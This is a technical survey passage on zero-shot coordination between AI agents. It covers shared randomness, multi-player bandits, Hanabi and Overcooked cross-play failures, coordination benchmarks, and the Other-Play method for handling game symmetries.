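In the hat game without signals, the random deal of the hats links the players' guesses. A team can also link its choices by using a random number that every member sees. This doesn't help a team that only wants to maximise its average score in a cooperative game, because choosing at random among joint policies gives the average of their expected returns, which can't exceed that of the best policy. Shared randomness becomes useful when an opponent can predict a fixed plan.

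Suppose two teammates each pick a side of a coin while an opponent tries to guess their choice. The team wins if both members pick the same side and the opponent guesses the other. The opponent knows the team's strategy, so if the members always pick heads, the opponent always guesses heads and the team never wins.

Suppose the members choose independently, one picking heads with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. The team wins with probability $pq$ if the opponent guesses tails, and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if the opponent guesses heads. The opponent picks whichever guess is worse for the team. The product of the two probabilities is $p(1-p) \times q(1-q)$, which is at most $\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4}$, so they can't both be above one quarter. The team can therefore guarantee at most a one-quarter chance of winning, which it achieves if each member flips a separate fair coin.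 If both members can see one fair coin that is hidden from the opponent, they can always match and win half the time.

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Dicey Games*, studied an equivalent game in which the team has to match the opponent. A team of three wins one time in eight with independent choices and half the time with a coin that all three can see. They then asked what happens if each pair shares a random number that the third member can't see. Ignoring one member's shared numbers gives a quarter, but the team can do better. Each of the three numbers is between 0 and 1, and each member sees two of them. A member says heads if both are at least $\alpha$, and tails otherwise. All three say heads if every number is at least $\alpha$, and all say tails if at least two numbers are below it. The best $\alpha$ makes these equally likely:

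$$(1-\alpha)^3 = 3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$$

The solution is $\alpha \approx 0.347$, and the team wins about 27.8% of the time. Brice and colleagues proved that this is the best possible.

In longer games, a team can randomise over complete plans. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) describes an imaginary device that draws one joint plan just before play, after which each member follows their part. Researchers call this ex ante coordination. In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020) note that drawing from the best probability distribution over joint plans is the best a team can do, and they give a much faster way to find that distribution. The draw can also select a code, so an opponent who sees a signal does not know how the partner will read it.

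*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares teams that can only coordinate beforehand with teams that can also talk during the game and teams that can never talk. Adding a third teammate to the coin game shows the difference. This teammate sees the opponent's guess before the others choose but makes no choice. The team wins every time if this teammate can tell the others the guess, half the time if the team can only coordinate beforehand, and a quarter of the time if it can do neither.

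The losses grow quickly with the size of the team. If $k$ teammates must all match one of $m$ options, a shared random number raises their chance of winning from $m^{-k}$ to $1/m$. For five teammates and ten options, the chance rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten. But these games were designed to make coordination as valuable as possible. Celli and Gatti found that in randomly generated games, teams lost very little by being unable to communicate.

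### Multi-player bandits

The multi-player bandit problem, in which players choose among slot machines called "arms", requires roles, an agreed way to turn observations into actions, and shared randomness. There are $K$ arms, and arm $i$ pays 1 with an unknown probability $p(i)$ and otherwise pays nothing. In each of $T$ rounds, $m$ players each choose an arm and see only their own payout. They can't send messages, and players who choose the same arm lose reward. The team wants to find the best $m$ arms and put one player on each. Its regret is the expected payout of those arms minus the expected payout of the arms the players chose.

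One way to coordinate is to use the collisions themselves as a code. In *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (2021), players collide on purpose and the low rewards carry information. Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, proved that players can do well without any collisions. They gave a strategy with expected regret

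$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le O\big(m\,K^{11/2}\sqrt{T \log T}\big),$$

under which, with probability at least $1 - 1/T$, no two players ever choose the same arm. The bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Coordination is difficult because players see different payouts and so form different estimates. Suppose two players have to share the best two of arms A, B and C. If player 1 takes the best arm and player 2 the second best, they collide whenever A and B are nearly equal and the players rank them differently. They could instead agree that player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B whenever those are the best two. When B and C are close, the players may disagree about whether the best pair is A and B or A and C, so player 1 has to take A in both cases. Similarly, player 2 has to take B whether the best pair is A and B or B and C. Player 2 therefore takes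 C when it is paired with A, and player 1 takes C when it is paired with B. If A and B are close and the players disagree about which of these two pairs is best, both may choose C.

The solution is to add a buffer between the two cases, where player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B even though C is better than both. This prevents a collision with a partner whose estimates fall just outside the buffer, but it reduces their reward. If the buffer were always in the same place, some sets of reward probabilities would fall inside it for a long time. The players therefore use shared random numbers to place it, so that any particular set is unlikely to fall inside, and they narrow it as their estimates improve. Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, first found a collision-free strategy for two players and three arms, and the later paper extended the result to any number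 of players and at least as many arms.

The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The players agree on the complete strategy beforehand, and each has a different number from 1 to $m$.
- Each arm's payout probability stays the same throughout and is the same for every player, and the payouts are independent from round to round.
- The players know the number of rounds in advance.
- They all see the same source of random numbers. Unlike the coin in the team game, it can be public, but the payout probabilities must not depend on its future values.

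The proof is about how regret grows in the long run, and the strategy is not practical as written. It starts with $10^9 K \log(KT)$ rounds in which the players cycle through all the arms. Player $X$ chooses arm $X + t$ in round $t$, returning to the first arm after the last. With three arms and a trillion rounds, this phase lasts about 86 billion rounds. Two players who both thought they were player 1 would collide in every round of this phase.

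## Why search and learned policies fail between agents with no agreement

Agents that search or learn well individually can fail together for several reasons besides confusion over roles. The reason for the failure determines whether more computation, more training or more time watching the partner would help.

### Two players who search independently

SPARTA lets one Hanabi player search while the partner follows the blueprint, or lets both search if each can rerun the other's search. Lerer and colleagues also tested a version in which both players search and each wrongly assumes the other is following the blueprint.

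Suppose that under the blueprint Alice discards exactly when Bob has no playable card. On one turn, Bob does have a playable card, but Alice's search finds that discarding is slightly better than the blueprint's move, so she discards. If Bob follows the blueprint, this does no harm, because his next move comes from a fixed rule that Alice's simulations already include. But if Bob searches, he rules out every hand that contains a playable card, including the one he holds. He then picks the best move for the remaining hands, which Alice's simulations may never have included.

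Sometimes Bob's list of possible hands ends up empty, because the blueprint would not have chosen Alice's move for any hand on it. Lerer and colleagues avoided this by having each player allow some chance that the partner had departed from the blueprint. The list then never becomes empty, but it can still be badly wrong. For example, suppose Bob allows a 5% chance, spread evenly over Hanabi's 20 actions, and one in ten of his possible hands has no playable card. After Alice discards, he is 98% sure that he has nothing to play. If he allows 20%, he is only 90% sure, but he learns less from the moves on which Alice did follow the blueprint.

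The researchers also set a minimum estimated gain that a move had to offer before a player would leave the blueprint. With SmartBot as the blueprint, the average scores were:

| Minimum gain | 5% chance allowed that the partner left the blueprint | 10% chance allowed | 20% chance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.41 | 14.22 | 13.69 |
| 0.1 points | 23.62 | 23.48 | 22.41 |
| 0.2 points | 24.18 | 24.12 | 23.57 |
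| 0.5 points | 24.02 | 24.01 | 23.83 |

SmartBot scores 22.99 without search, and players who searched and left the blueprint freely scored about nine points less. When players left the blueprint only for an estimated gain of at least 0.1 points, they scored above SmartBot if they allowed a 5% or 10% chance that their partner had left the blueprint, and about 0.6 points below it if they allowed 20%. Most of the loss therefore came from moves that the searcher rated less than 0.1 points better than the blueprint's. Alice's estimate for such a move leaves out the harm it does to Bob's beliefs, and the minimum gain roughly compensates for that harm. The minimum can also be set too high, since players who never left the blueprint would score only 22.99.

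At the best settings, two independent searchers scored 24.18, while a single searcher whose partner followed the blueprint scored 24.21. The difference could be chance, but adding a second searcher did not raise the score. Players who also agreed on the search procedure reached 24.46. Even the independent searchers relied on an agreement that strangers would not have, because both knew the blueprint and mostly followed it.

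More simulations would make Bob's estimates more precise, but they would still be estimates over the wrong set of hands. The guarantee that search does no systematic harm doesn't apply, because its proof assumes exact beliefs. Bob could learn how often Alice leaves the blueprint by watching her, but he would need her search procedure to work out what a particular departure means. Training the two players together while both search could help, but that would amount to a new agreement.

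A similar problem can arise in robot teams that do share a planning procedure. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (2024) considers robots that plan without each other's latest sensor readings. Each robot works out the best plan for the whole team from its own beliefs, then carries out its own part. Suppose the best plan given robot 1's readings sends robot 1 to site A and robot 2 to site B, while the best plan given robot 2's readings sends robot 2 to A and robot 1 to C. Both robots then go to A, although neither plan sends them both there. Exchanging readings before planning would prevent this, but planning for longer would not.

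### Equally good conventions from separate training runs

Agents trained by self-play can play badly with one another even if each plays very well with its training partner. In their 2020 paper on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another (cross-play). Leaving out the worst agent raised the cross-play average only to 3.02.

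The researchers recorded how agents responded to each hint over 1,000 self-play games to find out what had gone wrong. One agent named the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. Another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card, which loses the team a life if that card is not playable.

Either reading would have worked if both agents had learned it. Hanabi's rules treat the five colours alike, so a convention that gives each colour a different meaning has 120 versions, one for each way of rearranging the colours. All 120 score the same in self-play, and which one a team adopts depends on chance events during training.

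The agents would have done far better by ignoring each other's conventions. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues trained agents to use only grounded information, and these averaged 20.92 points. That is about three points lower than agents that share conventions, and about 18 points higher than agents that misread each other's.

The size of the gap depends on how the agents were trained. One of the original SAD agents from 2019, which Hu and colleagues picked for its high cross-play score, averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. It did much worse with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with it. They lost all three lives in 85% of the games and averaged 9.15 points, even though the researchers let them keep the points they had scored before losing.

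More self-play of the same kind would not fix this, because the training score never includes games with a stranger. The clearest evidence comes from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They trained agents with independent PPO and varied the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping action probabilities spread out during training. After training, the agents always took their most probable action. These were the average scores:

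| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Larger bonus: self-play | Larger bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, the agents' self-play scores were already close to the maximum, so longer training could improve them very little. The larger bonus changed the learning rule and nearly closed the gap for teams of two to four. An arbitrary convention helps only if both players follow it consistently, and the bonus discourages the early habits that develop into such a convention. With the small bonus, larger teams did worse in cross-play, probably because they combined players from more runs, who all had to interpret the hints the same way.

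The larger bonus does not work everywhere. In the cooperative card game Yokai, separate runs became compatible only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

Greater general ability doesn't solve the problem either. Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write programs that play Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. When instructed to maximise the self-play score, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. When instructed to write programs that play well with independently written partners, more capable models wrote programs that were more compatible with one another.

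Watching the partner can help if the agent knows how to use what it sees. An agent that trains with only one partner never has to find out which convention its partner follows. Some Overcooked V2 layouts require the players to settle on a convention during the game. On one such layout, teams trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with others. The best programs in Chirra and colleagues' study scored 172 there in cross-play. Some of the programs the researchers examined signal the convention they intend to use, notice when the partner departs from it, and revise their own behaviour. Hanabi gives players less opportunity to adapt this way, because three misread hints can end the game before a player has worked out the partner's convention.

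### A free signal or a safe move

In Hanabi, agents have little choice but to communicate through hints. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu et al.) introduces the Cat and Dog game, which gives agents a safe alternative and is small enough to work out exactly.

Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. A barrier hides it from Bob. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off at no penalty. She can also remove the barrier, which reduces the team's reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the pet or ends the game for 0.5. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10.

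Two codes are possible: the light can mean "cat" and darkness "dog", or the reverse. The team's reward depends on Alice's choice and on whether Bob reads the light as she intended, assuming that he always guesses:

| Alice's choice | Same code | Opposite codes | Average if both cases are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | 5 | 5 |
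| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If $p$ is the probability that Bob uses the same code, signalling is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10,$$

which is more than 5 only if $p$ is above 0.75. If Bob realises that he doesn't know the code, he can end the game instead of guessing, but signalling is then worth only 0.5. Strangers should therefore remove the barrier. A team that has agreed on a code should use the light, and the agreement is worth 5 points to it.

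Self-play training leads agents to signal because their only partner knows the code. Hu and colleagues ran this training ten times and tested every pairing of the resulting agents. About half the pairings scored 10 and the rest −10. More training would not help, because each team already did perfectly in self-play. Solving the game exactly would not help either, because the two codes would tie for first at 10 points each, with removing the barrier below both.

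An agent can also be too pessimistic about its partner. If Bob chose at random among his three options, removing the barrier would lose about 4.8 points on average, so Alice would do best to end the game for 1 point. Hu and colleagues saw this behaviour in the first level of a cognitive hierarchy, a method that starts with a random player and trains each level to respond best to the levels below it. Higher levels adopted arbitrary codes, as self-play does, and no level learned to remove the barrier. To choose that move, Alice has to expect Bob to guess sensibly once he can see the pet, without expecting him to know her code.

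Whether the entropy bonus leads agents to the safe choice depends on the penalty for removing the barrier. Forkel and colleagues tested one version of the game where removing it subtracts 3 from the payoff and another where it subtracts 8. With the smaller penalty, a large enough bonus led agents from separate runs to remove the barrier. With the larger penalty, removing it still yields 2 if Bob then guesses correctly, but once the bonus was large enough to make separate runs compatible, Alice ended the game for 1 instead. The bonus also makes Bob's guesses less reliable during training. If Bob always guesses, removing the barrier is better than ending the game only if he is right more than 95% of the time with the larger penalty, or more than 70% with the smaller one.

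Alice can't learn Bob's code by watching him, because the game ends after his first guess. Suppose they play several rounds instead. If Alice signals in the first round and Bob guesses, they earn 0 on average, but they learn from the reward whether their codes match. If they then use a common code, from the third round on they have earned more in total than a pair that always removes the barrier. But if their codes differ, exactly one of them has to switch, because they fail again if each adopts the other's code. Learning from observation therefore still requires an agreement about who adapts, or some way to break the tie.

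Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that many language models also choose an arbitrary signal in this game, including some that recognise the signal as arbitrary.

### Ties between identical agents

Two vehicles meet at opposite ends of a tunnel wide enough for only one, so one has to wait while the other goes. If they run the same software, see mirror images of the same scene, and always take the action they rate highest, they will both go or both wait.

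Unlike the independent searchers in Hanabi, these vehicles may have perfectly accurate beliefs about each other. Lerer and colleagues give self-driving cars from a single company as an example where it is reasonable to assume that each agent knows the others' policies. That knowledge does not help here, because each vehicle can predict that the other will go, and both then conclude that they should wait.

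Two vehicles can avoid making the same choice by choosing at random. If each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go, exactly one goes half the time. If they can stop safely and try again, the chance that they fail ten independent attempts in a row is about one in a thousand. The random numbers have to be private, because vehicles that used the same random seed, as players do in multi-agent search, would make the same choice every time.

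Roles are faster, as in the telephone problem, but both vehicles have to know their numbers and apply the same rule, such as "the lower number goes first". *Off-Belief Learning* handles simultaneous choices similarly, by treating the players as if they moved one after another. The order can change the resulting policy, so separate designers would need to agree on it too.

Hayler and colleagues use a narrow tunnel as one of their nine test games. They report that this kind of failure has occurred among Waymo's deployed self-driving cars, citing a video from July 2024. DMNews' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a clip of two Waymo cars facing each other on a street with room for only one. The cars hesitate and repeatedly try to pass. Such videos fit the tie-breaking explanation, but they don't show how the software made its decisions.

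A stand-off between identical cars can have a cause other than a tie. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that three cars blocked a residential street. Two of them appeared to have hit each other, and the third apparently stopped because they were in its way.

More computation would not break a true tie, because identical calculations on matching inputs give identical answers. Joint training can teach one vehicle to go and the other to wait if each has its own number or its own network. But two vehicles that both learned to go will block each other when they meet. Observation helps only after the vehicles start to behave differently. If each waits to see what the other does, neither moves, and if each takes the other's hesitation as a sign to go, both set off at once. Real cars differ slightly in timing and in what their sensors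 detect, so one may eventually move far enough ahead for the other to give way.

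## How coordination between strangers is measured

The result of a test with unfamiliar partners depends on where those partners come from. Inter-seed cross-play pairs agents from separate runs of the same program. Most papers on zero-shot coordination report it because it doesn't require volunteers or a second research team. Chirra and colleagues call a high score necessary because, if a method's own runs cannot work together, nobody should expect them to work with unfamiliar partners. This argument is strongest when the partner was trained with the same learning rule. Two agents that each wait for the other to lead would fail together, but both might work well with a person who takes the lead.

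A high score between separate runs of the same program is not enough to show that its agents can coordinate with strangers. A designer could write "naming a colour means discard your oldest card" into the program, and agents from every run would share that convention, but other partners would not. Runs can also share habits that no one intended, because they use the same network design and training settings. Forkel and colleagues paired two-player Hanabi agents trained with different entropy bonuses, and the agents were almost perfectly compatible only when both bonuses were large and close in size. Networks without memory needed a much larger bonus than networks with memory.

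Researchers can also pair agents trained with different algorithms, as Keane Lucas and Ross Allen did in 2022. This is more demanding than zero-shot coordination, where designers agree on the learning rule. The score depends on which algorithms are in the pool. Scores from a held-out population, made up of partners the agent never trained with, likewise depend on which partners are included. Researchers produce these partners by varying seeds, networks, algorithms and the length of training. Chirra and colleagues object that variety alone doesn't make such a population resemble the partners an agent will meet. If nine of ten test bots use a colour hint to mean "play", an agent with the same convention gets a high average, whatever its future partners do.

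Bots that play like people are closer to the human partners many designers care about. Some learn from records of human games, and others, such as the Will-Hanabi bot, follow conventions that people use. Only a test with people shows directly whether an agent can work with them, but such tests are hard to run on a large scale because every new agent has to play new games with people.

### Separate implementations of one method

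Designers who agree on a learning rule still write their own code, and differences in that code might make their agents incompatible. In August 2026 Wolski and colleagues tested this for Other-Play, a learning rule that discourages arbitrary choices between equivalent options. They wrote 22 implementations that differed in network type, entropy bonus and smaller details, such as the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. They trained each implementation from eight random seeds, producing 176 policies for the card game Yokai.

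Eleven implementations that averaged below 5 points in self-play were discarded. Among the rest, agents trained from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89 points in cross-play (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Inter-seed cross-play was therefore a good substitute in this case for the more demanding test of pairing agents from different implementations.

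The study covers one game, one learning rule and one base algorithm, independent PPO. A single team wrote all the implementations, so they probably differed less than the work of separate teams would. Discarding the weak ones is reasonable because a designer would notice a poor self-play score, but some mistakes don't lower that score. Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is not among the details that Wolski and colleagues say they varied. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with both the colour symmetries and the rotations of the board scored 6.6 in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play, while agents trained with only the colour symmetries scored 7.6 and 2.1. A designer who overlooked the rotations would see a better self-play score and no sign that the agents coordinate poorly with strangers.

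### Overcooked and unfamiliar situations

In Overcooked, two cooks in a small grid kitchen carry onions to a pot, put the soup on a plate and deliver it. Researchers have used the game widely to test coordination with strangers. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most failures in the game come from situations the agent never encountered in training, such as a new partner moving differently or putting a plate on another counter, and have little to do with clashing conventions.

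A small game shows how agents trained together can fail with new partners. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always identify the animal without prior agreement. Ten pairs trained by self-play still failed when mixed, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

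To test the explanation in Overcooked itself, Gessler and colleagues let ten separately trained agents play with one another and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then continued training with its own partner, but started its practice games from the saved situations. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not form a shared convention that way. The average scores were:

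| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | With saved situations: self-play | With saved situations: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play improved greatly in the last three kitchens, which supports the argument. But gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained, so unfamiliar situations may not explain everything. The method also diagnoses the problem without solving it, because the saved situations came from games with the same strangers the agents later met in the test.

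A high inter-seed score doesn't guarantee that agents can coordinate with people. In the Cramped Room kitchen, agents from separate training runs worked together almost perfectly, but when Gessler and colleagues tested other researchers' published agents there, the agents got stuck if a person left plates on several counters.

### OvercookedV2

In the original game, both cooks can see everything, so neither needs to tell the other anything. OvercookedV2 limits each cook's view and draws a random recipe that only a cook near the recipe display can see. Starting positions can also be random. The randomness is needed because if every game started and unfolded in the same way, the cooks could memorise a sequence of moves even with a limited view.

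Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen, each in a simpler and a harder version:

- In grounded coordination, the cook who sees the recipe can pay to press a button that shows it to the other.
- In test-time protocol formation, there is no button, but both cooks learn when a delivery was correct. They have to use this feedback to settle on a signal during the game.
- In demo cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. A cook can show the recipe only by starting to make it.

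They tested ordinary self-play, self-play with saved situations, Other-Play, and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with many self-play partners at different stages of their training. Each cell gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score:

| Kitchen | Self-play training | With saved situations | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
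| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries and button presses lose points. Other-Play scored −3 in the simple test-time kitchen, far above −81, but two cooks who did nothing would score 0, so the higher score may reflect fewer wrong deliveries rather than successful coordination. Saved situations helped most in the simple demo kitchen, where they raised cross-play from 36 to 112, which suggests that unfamiliar situations still cause part of the difficulty there. In the other kitchens, most of the gap remained. Programs written by language models have since averaged between 120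 and 218 in cross-play on these six kitchens.

### Yokai

Hanabi has become less useful for comparing methods, because the best two-player inter-seed cross-play score, 24.46, nearly equals the same agents' self-play score of 24.49. Ruhdorfer and colleagues proposed Yokai as a harder test. The original game has two to four players and 16 face-down cards in four colours, but most experiments use a smaller version with two players and nine cards in three colours. The team wins if the cards of each colour end up connected. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. Each hint card shows one or two colours. Players place it on top of another card, which nobody may then move or look at.

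A player can end the game at the start of a turn instead. If the cards are in the right groups, the score is

$$S = 5\,n_{\text{face down}} + 2\,n_{\text{unplaced}} + n_{\text{correct}} - n_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the four numbers count hints still face down, hints turned over but not placed, correct hints and wrong hints. A team that uses all four hints correctly scores 4, while stopping earlier can earn much more. A team that stops with the cards in the wrong groups earns nothing.

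Yokai players can save turns by interpreting each other's moves. If Alice knows that a card is blue, and Bob looks at it and another card and then puts the two together, she can infer that the other card is blue too. Such inferences also help in Hanabi, but its hints are always true and its cards stay in a few fixed positions. In Yokai, players have to track cards as they move around the board, interpret hints that may be ambiguous or false, and decide when they and their partner know enough to stop.

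These are the average results over 12 seeds per method, with a memory aid that keeps showing agents the colours they have already seen:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Games won by stopping early, self-play | Games won by stopping early, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 18% |
| Independent PPO, large entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 | 95% | 50% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 84% | 63% |
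| Off-Belief Learning, best level in cross-play | 4.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 53% |

When ordinary PPO agents stopped early, they were right 92% of the time with their training partners and 50% with strangers. The other three methods rank differently in Hanabi than in Yokai. In Hanabi, the large entropy bonus does best, followed by Off-Belief Learning and then Other-Play. In Yokai, Off-Belief Learning is clearly last, but the gap between the other two is uncertain because the entropy method's result of 4.1 has a standard error of 0.8. Yokai versions with four players or 16 cards don't yet test coordination with strangers, because the agents scored close to zero even in self-play.

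Five people, playing in pairs, averaged 5.7 points over 25 games. They stopped early in 65% of the games and were right every time. They played without a memory aid, a condition in which Other-Play with the same kind of network scored 0. Each pair had a practice round and then played five games together, so the partners had some chance to get used to each other. Ruhdorfer and colleagues offer the human result only as a rough illustration. Programs written by language models have reached 7.3 in cross-play with the aid and 6.9 without it.

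### AH2AC2 and bots trained on human games

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, or AH2AC2 (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), replaces human Hanabi partners with bots that anyone can test against under the same conditions. The bots were built from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games played on hanab.live by players using the H-Group conventions.

They first trained networks to predict the human player's next move. These imitators coped badly with positions that were missing from the data, and in three-player games among themselves about 71% ended with a score of zero. The researchers then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator. Training minimised

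$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{imitator}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{bot}}\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss for independent PPO, which falls as the bot learns to score more. The second measures how far the bot's action probabilities have moved from the imitator's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training with this loss cut the share of three-player games that scored zero to about 0.3%.

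The finished two-player bots predicted 63% of human moves in games held back from training, slightly less than the imitators. They also gave hints about as often as people did and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. These checks suggest that the bots can stand in for experienced hanab.live players who use the site's conventions, but not for beginners or people with other habits. The bots react to what their partners do but do not learn from one game to the next. The lowest score in the 3,079 games released to the public is 13, so if the full collection is similar, the bots had few examples of how people play when a game goes badly. Dizdarević and colleagues leave tests of the bots with human partners to future work.

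The researchers keep the bots on their own server, so that nobody can train against them. Each entrant registers in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games. The first two-player results included:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner an imitator of the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
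| Independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitator of the released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| The human-play bots in self-play | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-Belief Learning came first without using any human games. Other-Play's result suggests that inter-seed tests can understate how much scores drop with other kinds of partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues cite earlier Other-Play agents that scored 24.06 in self-play and 22.07 in inter-seed cross-play. That drop is much smaller than the one with these bots, though the agents came from different experiments.

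### Clustered scores, repeated pairings and lost games

The average score across pairings can be one that no pair produced. In the Cat and Dog game, pairings of self-play agents averaged about 0, but every pairing scored either 10 or −10. If only two agents had been trained, there would have been an even chance that they shared a code and cross-play looked perfect. The chance that all the agents share a code falls to one in eight with four training runs and one in 128 with eight. Wolski and colleagues found that Yokai scores also form clusters, so a test needs enough runs to find every cluster.

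In AH2AC2, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play have almost the same mean score, but Other-Play's median is three points higher. Other-Play probably scores well in most games and zero in many others. If its nonzero games averaged 19 points, about 27% of its games must have ended in zero.

Pairing every run with every other also makes the results look more certain than they are. Eight runs give 56 pairings, counting both seatings, but each run appears in 14 of them. In one of Wolski and colleagues' implementations, three of the eight runs were weak, and 36 of the 56 pairings would include at least one of them. Forkel and colleagues show that the average over all pairings is correct in expectation, but the usual standard error is not, because it treats the pairings as independent. For two-player games, they propose using each run in only one pair. Eight runs then give four independent scores,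 and the standard error is the standard deviation of those scores divided by $\sqrt{4}$.

This takes a lot of computing time, since one two-player Hanabi run took them more than 40 hours on a graphics processor. For their main Hanabi results they trained four runs and used the usual formula, so the standard error of 0.02 on their best two-player score of 24.46 may be too small. Their code plays 5,000 games in about a quarter of a second, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of runs, and playing more games does not reduce it.

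Hanabi scores also depend on whether a team keeps its points when it loses its third life. Under the AH2AC2 rule, the team scores zero. Suppose one agent always scores 18, and another scores 24 in two-thirds of its games and loses its third life with 15 points in the rest. The second agent averages 21 if it keeps its points and 16 if it doesn't, so the rule decides which agent ranks first. The agent that played with the board game club averaged 9.15 under a rule that let it keep its points. Since it lost all three lives in 85% of the games, it could not have averaged more than 3.75 under the AH2AC2 rule.

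## Other-Play and the symmetries of a game

Designers who agree on a learning rule but not on a policy need the rule to produce compatible policies in separate training runs. Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play for this purpose in 2020. It trains each agent to play with a partner that settles arbitrary choices at random.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn 1 if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers can only pick at random, which earns 0.1 on average.

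Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1. Strangers who avoid it because it pays less still have nine identical levers to choose from, and they earn about 0.11 on average. If both pick the 0.9 lever, they match and earn 0.9. Other-Play chooses this lever, but self-play does not, because two agents that train together can settle on one of the levers that pay 1. Hu and colleagues trained agents with 30 random seeds for each method. The self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs, while the Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both groups.

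The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent meant to be paired with partners trained by self-play should pick at random among the levers with a reward of 1, since those partners never pull the 0.9 lever.

People often solve such problems with information from outside the game. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark. Other-Play assumes that the designers share no such information and can use only the structure of the game.

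### Symmetries and the objective

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling $\phi$ of its states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged:

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s, a)$$

The same must hold for the observation probabilities and the starting state. In the lever game, any relabelling of the nine equal levers among themselves is a symmetry, but one that moves the 0.9 lever is not. In Hu and colleagues' example of a robot in a room with its goal at the centre, mirroring the room is a symmetry if "left" and "right" also swap.

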